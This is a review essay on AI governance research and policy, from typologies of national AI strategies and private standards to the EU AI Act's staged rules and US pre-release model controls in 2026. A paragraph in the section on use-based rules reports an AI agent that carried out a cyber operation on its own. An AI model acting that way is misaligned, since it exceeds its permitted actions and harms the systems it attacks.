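In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) ask what role governments see for themselves. They classified 1,829 policy measures in the AI strategies of 22 countries and the EU, as these stood at the end of 2020. China's strategy had by far the most measures, 219, while Austria's had only 10. Across all the strategies, 816 measures were public investments, for example in research programmes or infrastructure, and only 158 were laws or other hard regulations.

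The study sorts governments by how much they intervene and by whether they mainly want to promote AI or control its risks. This gives four types:

| | Mainly promotes AI | Mainly controls risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervenes actively** | Entrepreneurial state: invests, builds networks and buys AI itself | Regulatory state: passes laws and sets up oversight bodies |
| **Holds back** | Market-oriented state: offers incentives and leaves development to firms | Self-regulation-promoting state: encourages industry codes, standards and labels |

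These are ideal types, so a country's strategy can resemble more than one. Djeffal and colleagues scored each strategy from 0 to 1 for its closeness to each type and counted anything above 0.5 as a resemblance. Germany scored 0.75 as an entrepreneurial state and 0.63 as a regulatory one, while the United States scored 0.58 as market-oriented and 0.57 as self-regulating. Ten strategies resembled both the entrepreneurial and regulatory types. Strategies that resembled one of the two hands-off types, market-oriented and self-regulating, tended to resemble the other too, as Sweden's and Russia's did.

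The main division was between governments that intervene and governments that hold back. Most governments that wanted to actively promote AI also wanted to regulate it, at least on paper, which is evidence against the common idea that a country must choose between innovation and rules.

The introduction describes these clusters as two camps, but the scores don't divide so neatly. Japan's strategy, for example, resembled both the entrepreneurial and the self-regulating type. The clusters may also partly reflect document length, because the types depend on above-average numbers of certain measures. The three strategies with the fewest measures, from Austria, France and Sweden, all fell into the hands-off camp, even though France relied heavily on direct regulation in the few measures it had.

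Djeffal and colleagues also found references to public responsibility, such as protecting rights, involving the people affected or using AI for social goals, in 400 measures, or 22%. Of these, 311 described active steps during the development or use of AI, and 89 flagged an issue for politicians to deal with later. Only about 5% of all measures involved public participation. The share of measures that mentioned responsibility depended little on the type of state, so hands-off governments were not clearly less likely to mention it.

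Counting mentions is a poor way to predict what governments will do. A small voucher scheme counts as much as a national research programme, and a strategy is partly a way for a government to advertise itself. The EU is the best example. Its strategy scored only 0.51 as a regulatory state, meaning it barely resembled one, yet the Commission proposed the AI Act a few months after the data ended. Djeffal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that American policy in practice may be quite different from the market-oriented approach in the country's strategy.

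Büthe et al. are less careful in the introduction, where they write that governmental AI governance focuses very much on the national level, "as shown by Djeffal et al." (Djeffal co-wrote both articles.) But Djeffal et al. set out to collect only national strategies and the EU's, so they were bound to find mostly national governance. To compare levels, researchers would also have to sample measures from international organisations, as the Council of Europe did for its inventory. Büthe et al. may still be right that national rules have more force, but this study cannot show it.

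### Companies, charities and the state

In *Governing AI through ethical standards*, Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) emphasise that governments are not the only ones writing rules. They ask how companies and civil society groups that set ethical standards for AI relate to the state, and borrow three patterns from research on private governance in other fields. Two of the four authors worked at the Responsible AI Institute, itself a private organisation in this area.

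In the pattern Auld and colleagues call "oppose and fend off", private rules substitute for public ones. A company might publish an ethics code to persuade lawmakers that they need not act, while a charity might press the company directly because legislation is slow. Under "engage and push", private groups feed proposals into lawmaking, often because only a government can hold their competitors to the same rules. Under "lead and inspire", private groups try to change how people understand AI ethics. Auld and colleagues thought that "engage and push" was the pattern in 2022, and saw little sign yet of "lead and inspire".

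They did not expect this to last, and named three sources of instability. The first is shifting demands for governance. The second is focusing events, such as a serious accident, which can suddenly draw attention to a problem. The third is that standards written mainly in some parts of the world may leave out the concerns of other regions, giving them a reason to write their own.

The introduction mentions this instability but later treats the move towards engagement as a lasting trend, citing it as evidence that companies often welcome binding rules. Auld and colleagues were less optimistic, expecting more private governance that aims to keep the state out and more that tries to redefine AI ethics.

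By 2025 and 2026, no single pattern fitted everywhere. "Engage and push" still describes Europe fairly well. Under the AI Act, a system that follows officially recognised European standards can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, so firms have a strong reason to help write those standards. In the United States, the federal government already favoured a market-led approach, so companies had less to oppose in Washington and more in the states, where Colorado and Utah had passed their own AI laws.

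Mueller and Yoo argue for relying on voluntary private standards, written by companies, academics and civil society together. They say these standards draw on more expertise than traditional regulation, adapt faster and apply across borders more easily. They admit that nobody has to follow such standards and that industry can capture the process, but they think good design and government support can make these problems manageable. Their best point is that critics should compare private standards with real governments, not ideal ones. Still, the firm most likely to cause harm may also be the most likely to ignore a voluntary standard. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found only a small overall preference for governments, so the public seems less hostile to private rules than one might expect.

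There are also signs of "lead and inspire". Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. It is not yet clear whether this will change anyone else's standards, and a company can lead in one area while lobbying against rules in another.

The patterns are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. If the works council representatives who spoke to Büthe were right, German employers engaged with the drafting of the AI Act to narrow their duties under it, so they were both engaging with the state and fending it off.

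### Flexible rules for self-driving cars

The last article covers a single use of AI, self-driving cars. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2022) compare how the UK and South Korea reformed their rules for these cars, and ask which country's rules are more flexible. They define flexible rules as ones that let companies choose how to meet an objective. A flexible rule might require a car to stop safely if its software fails, while a rigid one might specify which sensors and backup brakes the car must have, and could be out of date within a few years.

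Hong and colleagues built a set of indicators, based partly on a survey, that cover three aspects of regulation: the structure of the rules, the structure of enforcement, and regulatory feedback, which presumably includes how regulators learn from experience and revise their rules. They found British regulation more flexible than South Korean regulation and used the comparison to suggest where further reform could help. The work grew out of a 2019 project at the Korea Institute of Public Administration, where three of the four authors were or had been researchers.

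Büthe and colleagues expect the index to be useful "far beyond" self-driving cars. It might be, but the study tests it on only two countries and one technology. They also say the study shows that detailed rules about product design make fast-changing technology harder to regulate. That is plausible, but a measure of flexibility cannot establish it, because it does not measure whether British roads are safer or British companies more inventive. Someone would have to compare accidents, investment or the number of cars on the road under each set of rules.

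Flexibility also has drawbacks, because a company that may choose how to comply has to guess whether the regulator will accept its choice. In the introduction, Büthe and co-authors urge governments to settle quickly what counts as a "safe condition" for a self-driving car, and say that manufacturers often welcome binding rules because the rules remove uncertainty.

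## Should rules target the uses of AI rather than the technology?

Even flexible rules for self-driving cars regulate a product. At the end of the introduction, Büthe and colleagues note that the special issue, like most work on governing technology, treats AI itself as the thing to govern. They suggest that lawmakers could instead focus on what people and organisations do with AI, because the main goal is good outcomes and avoiding bad ones.

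### The health-data example

With enough medical records, an AI system can estimate how likely each person is to fall ill. Employers could use these estimates to turn down applicants, and insurers to refuse customers. Many countries try to prevent this by restricting who may collect medical data, combine it with other data or analyse it.

These restrictions hold back insurers, but also researchers looking for treatments for rare diseases and health officials watching for epidemics. Büthe and colleagues think it might be much better to loosen the limits on the data and the tools. The law would instead forbid insurers to deny coverage, and employers to discriminate, because of a person's health, and the state would enforce these bans vigorously.

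They add that the state might subsidise high-risk customers. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably the effect on prices. In a made-up example, an insurer has 100 customers. Ninety cost it €1,000 a year each and ten cost it €11,000 each. If it has to cover everyone at one price, it must charge €2,000 to break even. Some of the healthy customers may then leave, which raises the price for the rest. If the state pays €10,000 towards each of the ten expensive customers, the price falls to €1,000.

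The ban also needs careful wording, because an insurer forbidden to refuse a sick customer could still quote her €11,000, which for most people amounts to a refusal.

Büthe and colleagues say only that their approach "might" be better, and admit that it would have challenges of its own. It depends on four premises:

- Outcomes are what matter.
- AI is too unpredictable for rules on the technology to work well.
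- Such rules cost people benefits that nobody notices losing.
- The state can define abuses, detect them and punish the people responsible.

### Do the premises hold?

Many people seem to care about more than outcomes such as jobs and insurance. In four of Ehret's five countries, respondents were more likely to prohibit an algorithm that collected data without consent. If a stranger reads a woman's psychiatric records, she loses privacy even if she keeps her job and insurance. Lawmakers could count that loss as a bad outcome too, but a ban on discrimination would not prevent it, so they would have to keep some limits on the data.

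Rules on uses also have to deal with unpredictability, because nobody can list every abuse in advance. The EU's AI Act originally banned eight practices, and in 2026 lawmakers added a ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. But they only had to add an item to a list, whereas covering general-purpose models had required a new chapter.

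The premise about unseen benefits is correct, since patients can't complain about the absence of a drug that nobody developed. But the benefits lost to restrictions may still be smaller than the harm the restrictions prevent.

The premise about enforcement is the weakest. An insurer that breaks the ban can give the customer another reason for refusing her, or use a model that infers illness from her shopping without medical records. She sees only her own refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many customers. To catch the insurer, the state would have to make it keep records of what its system did and show them to inspectors, which would regulate the system as well as its use.

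Governments struggle to list even their own AI systems. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, report that the Dutch public register contains only 5% of the AI systems reported in the Netherlands. France's family benefits agency initially refused to release the code it used to score claimants, arguing that releasing it would help fraudsters.

Punishment also comes too late for some harms. A court can order an insurer to take a customer back, but it cannot make leaked medical records secret again or undo a cyberattack on a hospital.

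Rules that target uses work best for a system with one purpose, because its maker knows what that purpose is. The maker of a general-purpose model can't know every use. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The law can still punish people who misuse the model if the police can find them, but a safeguard built in before release might prevent thousands of abuses.

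AI can sometimes cause harm without anyone misusing it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, July 2026) describes an AI agent that unexpectedly carried out a cyber operation on its own, the first reported incident of its kind. A law against misuse is little help in such cases unless someone is also held responsible for accidents. The EU had planned a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, a good example of a rule about outcomes. It withdrew the directive in February 2025 but kept its rules on models.

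### How the EU combines the two approaches

The AI Act mostly sorts AI by use. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. It classes others as high-risk, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. But companies that make general-purpose models have duties no matter how people use the models. For example, they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

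These rules take effect in stages, and the EU postponed some of them in July 2026. The current dates come from *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement against makers of general-purpose models |
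| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (postponed from August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (postponed from August 2027) |

The rules on models are therefore already in force, while job and loan applicants must still wait for many of their protections. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

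The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards for them were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. These delays count against the idea that rules on uses avoid the technology's complexity. A hiring tool is high-risk because of its use, but its maker's duties cover how the tool is built, tested and documented. A plain ban on discriminating against sick applicants would need no such standards, although inspectors would still need a way to recognise discrimination.

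Critics disagree about how much the postponement changed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo considers the high-risk rules too demanding and thinks the EU has only delayed the problem. If Raposo is right, the same dispute will return in 2027.

The new ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent is the best example of combining the two approaches. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies may still develop AI that can generate or alter images. But they may not sell a system intended for making intimate images of people without consent, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images if it lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse such requests. Users break the rule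 only if they set out to make these images, so someone who uses a poorly protected system for holiday photos does not break it.

Requiring companies to have reasonable safeguards fixes much of what is missing from a ban on abuse alone. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse and companies for carelessness, even if a company never learns who misused its system. The hard part will be deciding which safeguards are reasonable, especially for models that anyone can download and alter.

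### American action on particular models

The United States also combined the approaches in 2026, but with much less law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This use-based measure relies on existing criminal law.

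The same order sets up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this counts as a licensing requirement.

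Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only", because developers have seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. The think tank is a strong critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a de facto licensing system.

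There is a reasonable case for acting before a model is released, because a prosecutor can step in only after someone has broken into a computer, when the damage may already be permanent. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could still miss dangerous models if developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the problems.

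Secrecy is the bigger problem. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, explains that the administration has not published its framework, so it is unclear which models it covers. A defendant charged under a hacking law can read the law and argue about it in court, but a company whose model fails a classified test may not know what to argue against. This openness is an advantage of rules on uses, though Congress could give developers similar protections by writing public rules for models.

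### The case for regulating decisions

Mark and Morison, legal scholars at Queen's University Belfast, make a more developed case for targeting uses rather than the technology, but only in the public sector. They focus on "algorithmic decision making", which covers any system that takes over all or part of a decision. This includes both the simple rule-based software that Britain's Home Office uses in immigration cases and the machine-learning model that its welfare department uses to assess claims for risk.

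One of their reasons is that government bodies use AI most often for operational decisions, so a rule about decisions would cover much of what matters. Another is that such a rule would still apply as the technology changes and would not require a definition of AI, which the British government has declined to give. Under such a rule, a narrow definition would not have helped the employers who reportedly wanted one in the AI Act, because a hiring filter and a ranking produced by machine learning both help decide who gets the job.

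"Governing AI – attempting to herd cats?" lists Australia's "Robodebt" scheme as a failure. The scheme wrongly told many people that they owed money to the welfare system. It averaged their incomes and used no machine learning, so a law limited to AI might have missed it.

American law already partly targets the uses of AI. In 2023 four federal agencies announced that their existing powers also applied to automated systems, and people have used credit and civil rights laws to challenge discriminatory automated decisions. But Mark and Morison point out that older laws leave gaps. Most American rules, for instance, give people no right to an explanation, whereas the AI Act provides one for high-risk decisions.

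Büthe and his co-authors' approach of regulating uses is convincing for decisions about people, where someone can identify the person affected and often reverse the result. It is much less useful when someone uses a model to attack a power station, because no official has made a decision that anyone could appeal. For that kind of harm, rules on the model itself are hard to avoid.

### From shared principles to hard and soft rules

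Büthe and colleagues also argue that ethics and law should develop together. They see near-global agreement on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. These can guide developers before lawmakers know enough to write detailed rules, but they are too abstract for engineers to apply directly. With a few exceptions, such as Google, Microsoft and Daimler, big companies had made only vague commitments by 2022. The authors expected even less from startups, which worry about surviving the next few months.

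Büthe and his co-authors want rules for each application of AI, with binding law for critical uses and ethics codes for the rest. For example, the law might require that rejected job applicants be told the main reasons for the decision, while transparency in an app that recommends music might be left to a voluntary code.

To decide which uses are critical, they point to a five-level "criticality pyramid" that Germany's Data Ethics Commission published in 2019. Applications at the bottom have little or no potential for harm and need no special rules. On the second level, companies have to be open about their systems and accept checks afterwards. Systems on the third level may need approval before use, and those on the fourth may also need continuous official monitoring. At the top, where the potential for harm is untenable, the state bans the application fully or in part.

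The AI Act has a similar pyramid with four levels, so this part of the advice closely matches what Europe did. But a general-purpose model has no natural place on a pyramid of uses, because the same model can suggest recipes and rank job applicants. Soft rules also rely on goodwill, so they are unlikely to work well on the makers of apps that undress people in photographs.

### When a safeguard makes people less careful

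Büthe and colleagues also give advice about AI that recommends a decision but leaves the choice to a person. They cite research that found people like AI much better in this role, but they worry about what the political scientist Robert Jervis called "system effects", the indirect consequences that arise when people change their behaviour in response to a measure.

Jervis gives the example of oil tankers. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, the United States required new tankers using its ports to have double hulls. Shipping companies had paid more for these ships, and they or their captains used the extra protection to go faster and take more risks. In Jervis's account, this mostly cancelled the environmental benefit. He was writing in 1997, when many tankers still had single hulls, so it was early to judge the rule's effect.

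Büthe and colleagues expect something similar with AI. The system quickly produces one confident recommendation, and there no longer seem to be other options. The user assumes the computer has considered everything, concludes that a mistake is less likely, and takes a risk she would otherwise have avoided.

This is different from trusting bad advice. A doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis relies on it too much. She behaves like the tanker captain if she chooses a more dangerous operation because the system makes her feel safe, which she may do even when the diagnosis is right. The introduction does not estimate the size of either effect. A good experiment would give doctors the same cases with and without AI advice, make some of the advice wrong, and record both their mistakes and the risks they took.

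If the effect is large, it weakens human review, one of the most popular safeguards. EU data protection law restricts certain decisions that a machine makes alone, but a quick human approval may be enough to satisfy the law's wording. Rules against abuse won't help either, because nobody involved intends harm.

Training staff who work with AI might help, but the EU has also relaxed its rule on that. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that these staff understood AI well enough. Since the 2026 amendment, companies only have to take measures to support that understanding.

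### Counting the benefits people never get

Büthe and colleagues complain that public debate, especially in Europe, often focuses on prohibitions and the risks of change. They want policymakers to also consider what people lose when a rule delays or prevents a useful technology. These losses are easy to overlook because a technology's benefits often become clear only late in its development.

Büthe and co-authors use care robots as an example. Schönmann and co-authors found in 2022 that people who depend on extensive daily care were much more aware of the robots' possible benefits than the general population. Someone who needs help to get out of bed may imagine being able to get up when she likes, while a healthy voter may think of an impersonal machine replacing a nurse. A government that asked only the average voter would miss the perspective of people who need care.

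The same example shows why adding up benefits and harms is not enough. The patient may gain some independence while a care worker loses her job, and even a large gain for the patient doesn't compensate the worker unless somebody arranges it. The patient may also lose if her local authority uses the robot as a reason to cut visits from people. Looser rules on health data raise the same problem, because everyone whose records go into the database shares the risk of a leak, while the main benefit may go to a few people with a rare disease.

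The benefits lost to a rule are also easy to exaggerate, because a company can promise almost anything about a product that doesn't exist yet. Policymakers should ask who would benefit, how soon, and whether a narrower rule would preserve most of the benefit.

Governments have become more receptive to such arguments since 2022. Mark and Morison find that the United States, the EU and China have all softened their approach since 2024 to favour innovation. One result is that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Employers avoid compliance costs until December 2027, but the delay hurts applicants whom a faulty hiring tool rejects before then.
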